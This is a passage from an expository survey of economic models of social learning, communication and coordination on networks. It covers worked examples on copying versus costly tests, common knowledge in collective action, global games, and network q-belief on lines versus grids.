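Dasaratha and colleagues prove a similar result for a large class of random networks. If everyone has many neighbours with each of at least two levels of signal quality, they can estimate the previous period's state almost perfectly. If all signals are equally good, people cannot achieve comparable accuracy in any large network, so differences in network position are a poor substitute for differences in signal quality. Calculations for real networks in Indian villages also indicate that a mix of signal qualities helps.

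#### When too many people copy

In Lévy and colleagues' model, a new generation chooses an action in each period, and the better action changes with a small probability between periods. Each person sees a few earlier choices. She can then rely on them or take a test, which may have a cost, to learn which action is currently better.

Suppose the right choice is worth 1, a perfect test costs 0.1, and the state changes in 1 percent of periods. Each person sees one choice from the previous period. In equilibrium, about 8 percent of people buy the test and the rest copy. Copying is right 90 percent of the time, so it is worth 0.9, the same as paying 0.1 to be certain. If more people bought the test, copying would be more reliable and nobody would want to pay, while if fewer bought it, copying would be less reliable and everyone would want to pay. The average payoff is 0.9, the same as if nobody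 could see anyone else's choice.

If people saw two choices, copied when the two agreed and tested only when they differed, they would eventually destroy the information in the choices. Suppose tests are right three times in four and 4 percent of people use the new program. About 8 percent of the next generation see one user of each program and take the test. If the new program is better, three quarters of them choose it, so its share rises to about 6 percent. If it is worse, a quarter choose it, and its share falls to about 2 percent.

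One good period and one bad period together therefore multiply a small minority by about 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Each program is better half of the time, so one of them eventually dies out, and the survivor is the better one only half of the time. As in the low-welfare theorem for strong links, people who all agree can't learn from one another. Here they can still learn by paying for tests, and in equilibrium some people do so even when they see two identical choices. Payoffs for matching neighbours would give them less reason to act on what they find.

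With larger samples and a state that rarely changes, nearly everyone makes the same choice at almost any time. After a change, people stay with the old choice for a while and then switch very quickly once enough of them have noticed. If the test is perfect and costs 0.1, and people see choices from the previous period, they spend about 10 percent of the time agreeing on the wrong action. This holds however many choices each person sees, except in equilibria that Lévy and colleagues consider pathological.

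Better tests can make people worse off. When tests are very accurate, everyone who takes one reaches the same conclusion, so dissent disappears quickly. Less accurate tests leave a few people choosing the other action, and society can learn from them when the state changes. Outdated consultants help head office in the same way in Acemoglu and colleagues' star. If people see three others' choices and tests are right at most two times in three, there can be an equilibrium in which people safely copy a unanimous sample and do better on average than they would without seeing anyone. The state must rarely change and the population must turn over slowly for this to hold. So if tests become more accurate and their price rises by the same amount, welfare can fall.

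A planner who dictated everyone's strategy could keep nearly everyone on the right action at almost no cost, because only a negligible share of people would need to take tests. People left to themselves don't achieve this because whoever takes a test bears its whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to those who later see her choice.

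## Information and matching payoffs on different links

In the leading model, Ann learns news fastest from the same teammates who keep her on the old program. If information and matching payoffs run along different links, a group can be certain which action is better while its payoffs still depend on matching people who have heard nothing about it.

### An illustration with two groups

The following example uses the payoffs and beliefs from Acemoglu and colleagues but changes what the links carry. It is an illustration, not a published result.

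Ann's team of four now writes reports, and Ed's team of four edits them. Teammates talk all day, so their strong links carry full information about any program one of them has tried. But they never exchange files, so they gain nothing from matching each other. Each writer occasionally exchanges files with two of the editors, and each editor with two of the writers. Each of these weak links carries a matching payoff of τ, but the people it connects see only which program the other uses.

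Everyone starts on the old program, and then the writers learn that the new one is better. A writer with w weak neighbours gains 1 by switching and loses τw in matching payoffs, so she switches if τw ≤ 1 (ties go to the better action). Her teammates' choices don't affect her payoff. All four writers face the same choice, so either they all switch or none do.

The editors last heard that the old program was better. After a time s without news, their expected material gain from staying on it is g = e^(−λs). Suppose they don't ask themselves why the writers switched. An editor who follows gives up g and regains matches worth τw, so she follows if τw ≥ g. Everyone therefore reaches the better program only if

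g ≤ τw ≤ 1.

With λ = 1, w = 2 and τ = 0.25, τw is 0.5. The writers switch immediately, and the editors follow when g falls to 0.5, about 0.69 units of time after their last news.

The table shows results for other values of τ if the editors' last news is 0.3 units old when the writers switch, which makes g 0.74. The worse program counts as 0 in the payoffs.

| τ | τw | Writers | Editors | Payoffs just afterwards (writer, editor) |
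|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | Switch | Stay until their news is 1.61 units old | 1, 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | Switch | Stay until their news is 0.69 units old | 1, 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | Switch | Follow at once | 1.8, 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | Stay | Stay | 1.2, 1.2 |

In the last row, the matching payoff keeps the writers on the worse program. All eight people earn 1.2, although they would earn 2.2 if they all switched. When teammates had to match each other, three of them could leave the worse program by agreeing to switch together. That doesn't work here, because the writers' matches are all with editors. Ann would have to agree with one of her editors to switch together, which would give her 1.6.

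In the first two rows, the office splits. Each editor loses her matches during the split, but it ends if no more news arrives, because g keeps shrinking. The writers' confidence fades too, and they would eventually go back to the old program to match the editors. But the writers' news is more recent, so the editors always switch to the new program before that happens.

If τ were 0, the editors would never follow the writers, because old news never loses all its value. So the wish to match can help the better action spread, which it did not do in the welfare results for the leading model. It can also spread a mistake. Suppose the writers start undecided and rely on one report that is right three times in four. Their expected gain from switching is 0.5, which is enough to make them switch at τ = 0.2. If the editors' news is old enough, they follow the writers, and one time in four the whole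 office ends up on the worse program.

#### If the editors ask why

By switching at τ = 0.25, each writer gave up matches worth 0.5, which she would do only if she had learned that the new program was better. Editors who know the writers' payoffs therefore become certain of this too and switch at once, and everyone reaches the better program whenever τw ≤ 1.

This removes the split but does not help the writers who were held back. When τw is above 1, these writers stay on the old program whatever they know, so the editors learn nothing from seeing them stay. Patient writers might switch anyway if they were sure the editors would draw the right conclusion, but that depends on what each group knows about the other's beliefs.

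When information is imperfect, a stronger matching payoff also makes the writers' switch more convincing to an editor, because they need stronger evidence before they switch. One report that is right three times in four is enough at τw = 0.5, but they need two that agree at τw = 0.8.

### Learning from a few people and matching everyone

In *Learning to Coordinate in Social Networks* (Molavi, Eksin and colleagues, 2016), people want to match the whole population but see only their neighbours' choices. Every pair of people therefore has a matching payoff, but only some pairs have a link that carries information. The state is fixed, and people have private information about it.

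Molavi (2013), in *Essays on Learning in Social Networks*, works through the main case, in which an action is any number instead of a choice between two options. Someone who chooses a when the state is θ (theta) and the others' average action is m gets a payoff of

−(1 − c)(a − θ)² − c(a − m)².

The first term is the material payoff and the second is the matching payoff, which here depends on how far she is from the average. The weight on matching, c, is at least 0 and less than 1. Her best response is

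(1 − c) × (her estimate of θ) + c × (her estimate of m).

With c = 2/3, for example, someone who estimates that the state is 12 and the others' average is 9 chooses 4 + 6 = 10.

#### A worked example

Ann, Ben and Cara must each put a figure in a budget for the hours a program will save. Each wants a figure that is accurate and close to the other two, with c = 1/2. Their private estimates are 12, 4 and 8, equally reliable, and they have no other information. Ann sees both the others' figures, but Ben and Cara see only Ann's.

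| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Second round | 8.8 | 8.8 | 10.4 |
| Third round | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In the first round, each person's own estimate is their best guess of both the true value and what the others will write. By the second round, Ann has seen all three estimates, so her best estimate is their average, 8. She writes 8.8 because she expects the others to put a lot of weight on her 12. Ben's best estimate is also 8, the average of his own 4 and Ann's 12. He writes 8.8 because he and Cara have both seen Ann's figure, so it is his best guide to what Cara will write.

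Ben knows how Ann reasons, so in the third round he can work back from her 8.8 to Cara's estimate of 8. Cara works back to Ben's 4 in the same way. Everyone now has all the information, and they all write 8.

When the same three people averaged what they heard, they ended up at 9 because averaging gave Ann's estimate too much weight. Here the wish to match also gives her estimate too much weight in the second round, but the effect disappears once everyone knows what the others will do. If they all choose the same number, m equals a, and the best response is the estimate of θ.

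#### Why they agree

Molavi proves that people's actions always converge to the same number if the network is sufficiently connected. Each person's information only grows, so her action converges. By the imitation argument, if Ann keeps seeing Ben's action, her own must in the long run be at least as good for her as his would be.

This isn't enough on its own, because Ann and Ben are not matching exactly the same people. Ann's average includes Ben's action, and his includes hers. So Molavi takes a loop of people in which each observes the next, and adds up the comparisons around it. Nearly all the terms cancel, leaving the condition that the squared differences between successive people's actions add up to zero or less. Since squares can't be negative, every difference must be zero.

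The printed proof uses a loop that visits everyone exactly once, which a star does not have, although Molavi also uses a star as an example. The result still holds because the same terms cancel in a loop that returns to the centre between leaves.

Weak links are enough for agreement in the long run. Contacts can be rare and change over time, as long as they keep recurring and information can eventually get from anyone to anyone else. Molavi and colleagues extend the result to other games in which everyone's payoffs have the same form and each person wants to do more of something when others do more of it. This result does not cover the writers and editors, because each group wants to match only the other.

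#### When they use everything they know

People can agree without using all their information. In one of Molavi's examples, the state is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and two people each see one of two coins. The coins show the same face if the state is 1 and different faces if it is −1. Neither person can learn anything about the state from one coin, so both choose 0 whichever face they see. Neither can infer the other's coin from this choice, so they choose 0 forever, although they would know the state if they compared coins.

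Such failures occur only when the probabilities balance exactly. Suppose that when the state is 1, both coins show heads 51 percent of the time and both show tails 49 percent of the time. Heads is now slight evidence for 1, so someone who sees heads chooses a slightly higher number than someone who sees tails. Each person can then tell which face the other saw, and both know the state in the next round.

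Molavi proves that, with a fixed connected network, a bounded state and finitely many possible signals, people end up choosing as if they had pooled all their information, except in rare cases. These cases are rare in a topological sense, which does not guarantee that they are improbable. The theorem also requires that people's signals don't depend on what they have done, so it doesn't apply if people have to try a program to find out about it.

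The result relies on people noticing tiny differences in each other's choices and interpreting them correctly. If Ann and Ben can choose only between two programs, most of these differences are invisible. This is how, after one thorough test and one quick one, they could agree on the worse program forever.

#### Small steps

Being able to choose any number also prevents people from getting stuck. Suppose everyone is choosing 0, c is 0.9, and Ann alone learns that the state is 1. If she moved to 1, she would gain 0.1 but lose 0.9 in matching payoffs. If she moves to 0.1 instead, she gains 0.019 and loses only 0.009. Anyone who sees her move and knows her payoffs can then infer what she has learned. With only two programs to choose from, she can't take a small step, so strong matching payoffs can keep others from learning what she knows.

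Eksin, Molavi and colleagues (2013), in *Learning in Network Games with Incomplete Information*, give an example with only two actions, left and right. Kim, Lou and Max are in a line, so Kim and Max never see each other, but they earn something only if all three choose alike. There are three equally likely states:

- In state 1, each earns 1 if they all choose left.
- In state 2, nobody earns anything whatever they do.
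- In state 3, each earns 4 if they all choose right.

Kim can tell only whether it is state 3, Max can tell only whether it is state 1, and Lou knows nothing about the state. In state 1, Kim and Max choose left from the start, while Lou first chooses right because it might earn more. Lou then sees the other two choosing left and switches to left. All three have settled on the correct action, although Kim never finds out whether it is state 1 or state 2. In state 2, Kim keeps choosing left and Max keeps choosing right. They have no reason to agree, since nothing they could do would earn anything.

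#### How long agreement takes

Eksin and colleagues also simulated people estimating a share price of $5. Each person could choose any number, and the payoff gave equal weight to accuracy and matching others. In the smaller networks, everyone reached the best estimate in exactly as many rounds as the network's diameter, which is the largest number of steps needed to get from one person to another. This took four rounds on a line of five people, two on a star of five and five on a ring of ten.

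They also tried two networks of 50 people. One, with links only between people who were close together, had a diameter of 7. The other, with random links, had a diameter of 3. The number of rounds was again roughly proportional to the diameter. Long links therefore speed up agreement here, whereas they can slow it down exponentially in local interaction games. The speed of agreement depends on how quickly information reaches everyone, because nobody waits for a certain share of her neighbours to move first.

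Nobody has proved that agreement always takes about as many rounds as the network's diameter. When people don't care about matching, the proven upper limit is twice the number of people times the diameter, which is 700 rounds in the local network.

Each simulated person knows the whole network and works out everyone else's reasoning in every round, which takes a great deal of calculation. The simulations therefore show how fast perfectly rational people could agree, and real people may take longer.

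### Choosing whom to talk to

People usually have some control over whom they learn from, and they have most reason to learn about those they need to match. Calvó-Armengol, de Martí and Prat (2011), in *Communication and Influence*, take the matching payoffs as given and let people choose how much to communicate. (The journal *Theoretical Economics* published a later version in 2015.)

Each person i has her own local state θᵢ, such as demand in her sales region, and knows only that one. Her payoff is

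−dᵢᵢ(aᵢ − θᵢ)² − (the sum of dᵢⱼ(aᵢ − aⱼ)² over everyone else) − (the cost of communicating).

The weight dᵢᵢ measures how much person i cares about suiting her own circumstances, and dᵢⱼ measures how much she cares about matching person j. Before acting, she decides how much effort to put into speaking to each of the others and how much to put into listening to them. Nobody can lie, and more effort by either the speaker or the listener makes the message more precise.

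People communicate most with those they want to match, but information can also flow between people who gain nothing from matching each other. If Ann and Cara both need to match Ben but not each other, they still have a reason to talk. Ben's action depends partly on what Cara tells him, so Ann can predict it better if she knows about Cara's circumstances.

If two people start to care more about matching each other and less about matching a third, they put less effort into speaking to him. At first he listens to them more, because each of them now affects what both of them do, which makes their news more useful to him. But as they say less and less, he eventually listens less too, so their influence on him first rises and then falls.

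#### Too little speaking

People communicate less than would be best for the group, because they ignore the benefit to others. The shortfall is worse for speaking than for listening, because a listener uses what she hears to improve her own action, which affects every part of her payoff. The speaker gains only because that one listener matches her better.

Suppose speaking and listening cost the same, and everyone in a group of ten gives equal weight to her own circumstances and to matching each of the other nine. A planner would want the speaker and the listener to put in the same effort. When people choose for themselves, they put only √(1/10), or about 32 percent, as much effort into speaking as into listening. Calvó-Armengol and colleagues give an upper limit of 1/9 on this ratio for a group of this size, but they leave out the square root in their own formula, which makes the correct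 limit 1/3.

The gap depends on people speaking to one person at a time. Sending an email takes about the same effort however many people receive it, so email reduces the effort of speaking to each person but not the effort of listening.

#### Who has the most influence

A person's influence in this model is the total effect that a change in her local state has on everyone's actions. Calvó-Armengol and colleagues prove that when matching matters much more than local states and communication takes very little effort, influence depends almost entirely on the matching payoffs. If everyone puts the same weight on her own local state and the same total weight on matching, a person's influence is the sum of the others' influence, each multiplied by the share of their matching weight that they put on her. Google's PageRank uses the same idea to rank web pages.

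Influence works the same way when people repeatedly average opinions, except that the weights there measure how much people listen to each other. Here the weights measure how much people need to match each other, which in turn determines how much they listen.

For example, suppose a firm has one head, two deputies, four managers and eight workers. Everyone puts a weight of 1 on matching their boss and 1/2 on matching each subordinate. Based on these matching weights alone, the head and each deputy have 8/48 of the total influence, each manager has 4/48 and each worker has 1/48. If the managers and workers need to match each other four times as much, the head and deputies fall to 4/48 each, while each manager rises to 5/48 and each worker to 2/48. The managers now each have more influence than the head, although the chain of command is the same. Calvó-Armengol and colleagues compare this with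 the sociologist Melville Dalton's finding that middle managers at an American chemical plant had more real control than those at the top.

### Networks with several layers

Another way to separate information from payoffs is to connect the same people through two or more networks, called layers, which together form a multiplex network. In *Node-Wise Dynamic Optimal Control for Evolutionary Games on General Multilayer Networks* (2026), one layer determines whom people conform to and how strategies spread, and another determines whose actions affect their payoffs. A planner can change the payoffs on the second layer to steer what spreads on the first. The pressure to conform acts on the same links as social influence, as in Ann's original team, but the other payoffs depend on links in the second layer.

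Much of the work on games with several layers is about cooperation. According to the review *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* (2026), when only some people take their earnings on another layer into account, cooperation is highest when the layers are moderately coupled.

Shiu and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Coordination Games on Multiplex Networks*, study convergence. Each person has an opinion between 0 and 1 and wants it close to her neighbours'. There is no true state, so both layers carry matching payoffs and people can learn only what others think. A person's best response is the weighted average of her neighbours' latest opinions, so the model is a version of the DeGroot model in which people give no weight to their own opinion.

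#### Using both layers at once

If people respond to both layers in every round, they reach agreement whenever at least one layer would bring them to agreement by itself, even if the other layer alone never would.

Combining two layers of links can change how quickly disagreement shrinks. Suppose five people stand in a ring. The first layer links each person to the two beside her, and the second links her to the other two. On either layer alone, disagreement eventually shrinks to about 81 percent of its previous size in each round. With both layers, everyone is linked to everyone else, and it shrinks to 25 percent. After five rounds, about 35 percent of the disagreement can remain with one layer, but only 0.1 percent with both.

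People can also reach agreement more slowly using both layers than using either one alone. Shiu and Naghizadeh give an example with six people in which disagreement shrinks each round to 53 percent of its previous level on one layer, 68 percent on the other, and 69 percent when they use both. This can happen only if some people have more total link weight on one layer than on the other.

#### Alternating between layers

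People may instead use one layer at a time, for example by talking in person during the day and online in the evening. Agreement can then fail even if each layer would produce it alone. In an example with five people, who could be Ann, Ben, Cara, Dev and Ed, the links that cause the problem are these:

- In person, Ed listens only to Dev, and Cara listens only to Ann.
- Online, Ann listens only to Ed, and Dev listens only to Cara.

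During the day, Ed adopts Dev's opinion and Cara adopts Ann's. In the evening, Ann adopts Ed's opinion, which came from Dev, and Dev adopts Cara's, which came from Ann. Ann and Dev therefore swap opinions every day and never agree. The problem disappears if people give even a little weight to their own previous opinion, because Ann and Dev then move closer together each day.

Alternating between layers can also produce agreement that neither layer could produce alone. Suppose six people form two separate groups of three at work and two different groups of three online. Each group would settle on its own opinion if people used only one layer. By alternating, people carry opinions from one group to another until all six agree.

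The order of contacts can also change who has influence. In one example with three people, the third person's initial opinion has a weight of 1/3 in the final agreement if the group uses only the first layer, and 1/4 if it uses only the second. When the layers alternate, the weight is 2/5, more than on either layer alone. If people respond to both layers at once, the final opinion always lies between the ones each layer would produce alone.

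Shiu and Naghizadeh simulated both arrangements, using the two layers together and alternating between them, on real contacts among 72 high school students. One layer was Facebook friendships and the other was time spent face to face. They chose the students so that the face-to-face layer alone would not produce agreement. Adding the Facebook layer produced agreement in both arrangements. The students' opinions were random numbers and the simulation assumed that they would average them, so the result illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

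## Knowing what neighbours know

In the example of the writers and editors, a patient writer who knew that the new program was better might have switched if she had been sure how the editors would respond. More evidence about the program could not have made her sure, because her doubt was about other people's beliefs.

A higher-order belief is a belief about what others believe, or about what they believe others believe. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. People can all know that acting together would benefit them and still not act, because each also has to be confident that the others will act.

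### The square and the kite

*Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (Chwe, 1999) studies people deciding whether to join a revolt. Each person wants to join if the total number of participants, including herself, is at least her threshold, which here is a number of people rather than a share of neighbours. Her payoff depends on how many people join in the whole population, so she gains nothing from matching her neighbours in particular. Links only let people tell their neighbours their thresholds. Chwe assumes that a person joins only if she is certain that enough others will, and that people play the equilibrium with the most participation if there are several.

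Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev each have a threshold of 3. In the square, Ann is linked to Ben and Dev, and both of them are linked to Cara. In the kite, Ann, Ben and Cara are all linked to one another, and Dev is linked only to Cara. Both networks have four links.

In the square, Ann knows that she, Ben and Dev all have a threshold of 3, so she knows enough people are willing. But she knows nothing about Cara. If Cara would never join, Ben, who has heard nothing from Dev, would know of only two possible participants, himself and Ann, so he would stay at home. Dev would stay at home for the same reason. Ann can't rule this out, so she stays at home too. Everyone else is in the same position, so nobody joins.

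In the kite, Ann, Ben and Cara know each other's thresholds, and each knows that the other two know them as well. It is common knowledge among the three that they are willing, so they join. Dev stays at home because he has heard only from Cara.

Ann and Ben each have two neighbours in both networks, but the kite does better because their neighbours there know each other.

Someone who knows everyone's threshold can still stay at home. Suppose three people have a threshold of 2, and Ann and Ben both report to Cara but hear nothing from anyone. Cara knows that all three are willing. Because Ann and Ben don't know this, they stay at home, so Cara does too.

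### A hierarchy of cliques

Chwe (2000), in *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks*, asked which networks always make coordination possible. In this version, people are either willing or unwilling to join, and they tell their neighbours which. A willing person gains 1 by joining if enough people join and loses 1 if too few do. An unwilling person never joins. A network is sufficient if, when everyone is willing, there is an equilibrium in which they all join, whatever they believed about each other beforehand. A sufficient network is minimal if removing any single link would make it insufficient. Links can be one-way.

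Chwe proves that every minimal sufficient network is a hierarchy of cliques. The members of each clique all talk to one another and all report to everyone in the cliques directly below them. Later groups therefore learn about earlier ones, and the network creates common knowledge within each group.

Suppose Ann and Ben have a threshold of 2, and Cara and Dev have a threshold of 4. Ann and Ben need to hear only from each other, while Cara and Dev each need to hear from the other three. That takes eight one-way links, compared with twelve if everyone reported to everyone. With these eight links, Ann and Ben never find out whether Cara and Dev are willing.

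The same reasoning gives two minimal sufficient networks when all four people have a threshold of 3, according to *Play on networks 3* (2005), a set of lecture slides on the model. Three people can form a triangle and all report to the fourth, or the four can form two triangles that share a side. The kite lacks only the link between Ben and Dev to become the pair of triangles. With that link, Ben, Cara and Dev would have common knowledge that they were willing, and Dev would join.

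The need for common knowledge can give equally willing people very unequal prospects. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) finds that a person's clustering coefficient strongly predicts whether she can take part in tasks that require common knowledge, as does her betweenness, which measures how often she lies on the shortest paths between other people. Success is relatively equal when practices spread by contagion alone.

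### Strong links for small groups, weak links for large ones

Weak links reach more people, yet studies of protest tend to find that strong links matter more for taking part. One explanation is that close friends put more pressure on each other. Chwe (2003), in *Rational Ritual*, finds this reasonable but argues that strong links can be better even when only communication is considered. Two people with a strong link probably share friends, so the whole circle's willingness to take part can be common knowledge, whereas two people with a weak link usually don't know each other's friends.

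The disadvantage of strong links is that news spreads through them more slowly than through weak links. Chwe compares two networks of thirty people in which everyone hears from three others. If news travels one step per round, then after four rounds a person has heard from about a third of the population in the strong-link network and from almost everyone in the weak-link network.

In the 1999 article, Chwe measured this trade-off by simulation. He placed people at random on a square and made each person's neighbours either the three people closest to her or people drawn from the whole population. Information again travelled one step further in each period. When everyone has the same threshold, a person joins as soon as she knows of a large enough group whose members have all heard from each other. Strong links worked better when thresholds were low, and weak links when thresholds were high.

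With a threshold of 3, a triangle is enough to start. The networks of strong links had far more triangles, about 105 on average, against 18.5 when neighbours were drawn from the whole population. With a threshold of 15, half of a population of thirty must have heard from each other, which takes a long time if news stays within small circles.

Common knowledge also makes collective action less fragile than it is in the classic bandwagon model. Suppose there are thirty people, two with each threshold from 1 to 15. In the bandwagon model, the two people with a threshold of 1 join first, which brings in the people with a threshold of 2, and so on. If the first two had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would start. But two people with a threshold of 2 can start together if they talk to each other.

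In Chwe's model, people always tell the truth about their willingness to join, although revealing it could be dangerous in a revolt. They also know what would happen if enough people joined.

### Shared evidence and several equilibria

Carlsson and van Damme introduced global games in 1993. In these games, people are unsure about both the state of the world and each other. Everyone gets slightly noisy evidence about whether acting together would benefit them, and even when the noise is tiny, the result depends on whether people see the same evidence.

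Most of this literature considers only signals that everyone sees or that only one person sees. *Coordination with Local Information* (Dahleh, Tahbaz-Salehi and colleagues, 2016) adds signals that some but not all people see. In its model, everyone wants to match everyone else, so the pattern of contacts affects only what people know.

In their main example, a person can stay with a safe action worth 0 or take a risky one worth

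(share of the others who take it) − θ.

Suppose the risky action is switching to a new program and θ is the cost of switching. If θ is below 0, switching pays whatever the others do, and if it is above 1, it never pays. In between, it pays only if enough others switch. Each signal is θ plus some noise, and people switch if their signal is below a cutoff. With three people and almost exact signals, the possible cutoffs are:

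| Who sees what | Possible cutoffs |
|---|---|
| All three see the same signal | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Each sees a separate signal | 1/2 only |
| Ann sees one signal, and Ben and Cara share another | Anything from 1/3 to 2/3 |

When signals are separate, a person whose signal is at the cutoff thinks each of the others' signals is equally likely to be above or below it. She expects half of the others to switch, so she is indifferent only if the cost is one half. If the cost is 0.7, nobody switches, even though all three know that it is about 0.7 and that each would gain about 0.3 if they all switched.

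Shared signals allow people to switch at that cost but don't guarantee that they will. Three people who see the same signal might instead settle on a cutoff of 0.1 and miss nearly every opportunity.

Dahleh and colleagues give a general formula for the case where each person sees one signal. It amounts to saying that the possible cutoffs run from D/2 to 1 − D/2, where D is the chance that two different people, chosen at random, rely on different signals. In an office with two teams of four, where each team shares one signal, D is 4/7, so the cutoff can be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.71. With a hundred such teams, the range shrinks to between 0.496 and 0.504. In a large population, people who share information in small groups therefore behave almost as if each person had separate information.

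If people see more than one signal, their ability to coordinate depends on whether their information is nested. Suppose Ann reads one review of the program, and Ben reads that review and another one. Ben can predict exactly what Ann will do. If he estimates from both reviews that the cost is between 0 and 1, he does best by copying her, so they can use Ann's review to coordinate on either action. Dahleh and colleagues prove that there are always several equilibria if some group has nested information and shares no signal with anyone outside it.

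The condition about outsiders matters. If Cara reads only Ben's other review, there is just one equilibrium, and its cutoff is again 1/2 when reviews are nearly exact. Ben uses that review, which Ann can't see, to predict both the cost and Cara's choice. But if Dev also reads only that review, there are several equilibria again, because Cara and Dev can always predict each other.

There can be only one equilibrium even when every pair of people has some evidence in common. If there are three reviews and each of three people reads a different two, any two people share a review. But if the reviews are noisy enough, there is still only one equilibrium, because everyone remains unsure what each of the others has read.

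### A risky action that needs every neighbour

In *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning*, Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026) model both information and payoffs on a network. A person's payoff depends only on her immediate neighbours, but she can learn from people much further away.

The network is infinite and connected, and everyone has a finite number of neighbours. The state is high or low with equal probability. Each person gets one signal, which is right with probability p, and then sees the signals of everyone within r steps of her. She chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one. The risky action earns α if the state is high and all her neighbours take it too. Otherwise it loses β.

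She therefore takes the risky action only if she gives a probability of at least

q = β/(α + β)

to the state being high and all her neighbours taking the risky action. If the gain is 1 and the loss is 3, q is 0.75.

As r grows, everyone becomes almost certain of the state. Suppose people stand in a line, p is 0.7 and r is 100. Ann sees 201 signals. If 141 of them are high, her odds that the state is high are more than 10²⁹ to 1. Yet at q = 0.75, everyone in the line, including Ann, takes the safe action in every equilibrium, however large r is. But on a square grid, if r is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which people nearly always take the risk when the state is high and play safe when it is low.

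#### Network q-belief

To see which equilibria are possible, Rospuskova and colleagues define a series of conditions, each stricter than the one before:

- A person meets condition 1 if she gives a probability of at least q to the state being high.
- She meets condition n if she gives a probability of at least q to the state being high and all her neighbours meeting condition n − 1.

She has network q-belief if she meets every condition in the series. Condition 2 concerns what her neighbours believe, condition 3 concerns what they believe about their own neighbours, and so on. If everyone is linked to everyone else, network q-belief is the same as common q-belief, the usual approximate version of common knowledge. On other networks it is less demanding, because beliefs have to match only between neighbours.

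Someone with network q-belief gives a probability of at least q to both the state being high and all her neighbours having network q-belief. The rule "take the risky action if you have network q-belief" is therefore an equilibrium. It is also the equilibrium with the most risk-taking, because in every equilibrium only people with network q-belief take the risky action. So if nobody can ever have network q-belief, everyone always plays safe.

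#### Why the line fails

For every r on a line, Ann's right-hand neighbour Ben sees exactly one signal that she can't see, the one at the far right of his range. The proof tracks the uncertainty about that signal from person to person.

In this example, p = 0.7, q = 0.75 and r = 2, so everyone sees five signals. Ann, Ben and Cara stand next to each other in that order. The table shows what happens if the signals on the right are low.

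| | Signals seen | Probability that the state is high | Why the person plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cara** | 3 high, 2 low | 70% | 70% is below 75% |
| **Ben** | 4 high, 1 low | 93% | Even if the state is high, there is a 30% chance that Cara's last signal is low, and then she plays safe |
| **Ann** | 5 high | 98.6% | Even if the state is high, there is a 30% chance that Ben's last signal is low, and then he plays safe |

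Ann has the best evidence anyone can have, but she can't be more than 70 percent confident that Ben will take the risky action, so she takes the safe one.

A larger r makes the chain longer without making any step easier. Whatever Ann sees, someone more than 2r steps away may see only low signals and play safe. That person's neighbour on Ann's side can't rule this out, because it may depend on a single signal that she doesn't see. Even if the state is high, this signal is low with probability 1 − p. She therefore believes her neighbour will take the risky action with probability at most p, so she plays safe if q is above p. The same reasoning applies to each person in turn, back to Ann.

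Rospuskova and colleagues compare this to Rubinstein's electronic mail game. In that game, two players' computers automatically confirm each message, then confirm the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. A player can't be sure that her last message arrived, however many arrived before it. Distance along the line plays the same role as the number of messages in the game.

#### Bottlenecks

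The result extends to any network with a long enough path along which each person sees at most m signals that the previous one doesn't. Everyone in the network then plays safe if

q > 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

For example, suppose people stand in two parallel lines and each is also linked to the person opposite. The next person along sees two new signals, one in each line. With p = 0.7, the limit rises from 0.7 to 0.91, so the theorem rules out the risky action only if the loss is more than about ten times the gain.

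One bottleneck is enough to stop everyone from taking the risky action. A grid with a long single file of people attached to it fails just as the line does. If someone in the file never takes the action, her neighbours never do either, because each person needs all of their neighbours to take it. The failure then spreads from neighbour to neighbour across the whole grid. Rospuskova and colleagues don't consider people who need only some of their neighbours to act, for whom one holdout would matter less.

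The theorem does not cover values of q below the limit. But the line still does not achieve network common learning, which requires that, in the high state, people become almost certain to have network q-belief for every q below 1.

#### Why the grid works

On a grid, Ann's neighbour sees many signals that Ann can't. Rospuskova and colleagues call the signals that one person sees and her neighbour doesn't an information boundary. A larger boundary need not make neighbours harder to predict, because the average of many signals is much more predictable than a single signal.

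| | Signals Ann sees | Signals only her neighbour sees | Chance that fewer than 60% of these are high when the state is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, any r | 2r + 1 | 1 | 30% |
| Grid, r = 10 | 221 | 21 | 15% |
| Grid, r = 100 | 20,201 | 201 | About 0.1% |

The proof needs a rule for when to take the risky action, and anyone who takes it under that rule must be confident that their neighbours will take it too. A rule based only on the total number of high signals might not work. Ann could see enough high signals only because the signals on her far left, which Ben can't see, are unusually favourable. She would then know that Ben might not see enough.

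The proof therefore also requires enough high signals in every region that all members of some group can see. On a grid, these regions are tilted rectangles. The required share of high signals is slightly below p, with an extra allowance so that very small regions always meet the requirement.

If Ann's signals pass this test, the part of each region that she shares with Ben passes too. Ben can fail only if too few of the signals he alone sees are high. In the high state, the chance of this in any one region shrinks exponentially as r grows, while the number of regions is at most (2r + 1)⁴, which grows much more slowly. So Ann becomes almost certain that Ben passes. Each person who passes is also almost certain that the state is high, and in the high state almost everyone passes. The rule therefore sustains itself for any q below 1.

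The theorem applies to many networks besides the grid, but it guarantees only that coordination is possible. Everyone always playing safe is also an equilibrium, since nobody gains by taking the risk alone. The proof also gives little information about how far people need to see. At p = 0.7, its constants give a useful bound only when r is above about 85,000. The real requirement is probably much lower, but Rospuskova and colleagues don't estimate it.

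### When any common choice will do

Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz (2026), in *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks*, find nearly the opposite ranking of networks in a game with no state to learn. The two actions are equally good, like driving on the left or on the right, and people gain only by matching their neighbours. Before choosing, they can send private messages to anyone within r steps of them in the network.

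Hutchcroft and colleagues require strategies that treat the two actions alike, so each person is equally likely to choose either. Without this requirement, everyone could coordinate perfectly by always choosing one particular action, but that would assume they had already agreed on it. The researchers measure inefficiency as twice the fraction of neighbouring pairs that fail to match. It is 0 if everyone matches and 1 on average if everyone chooses at random.

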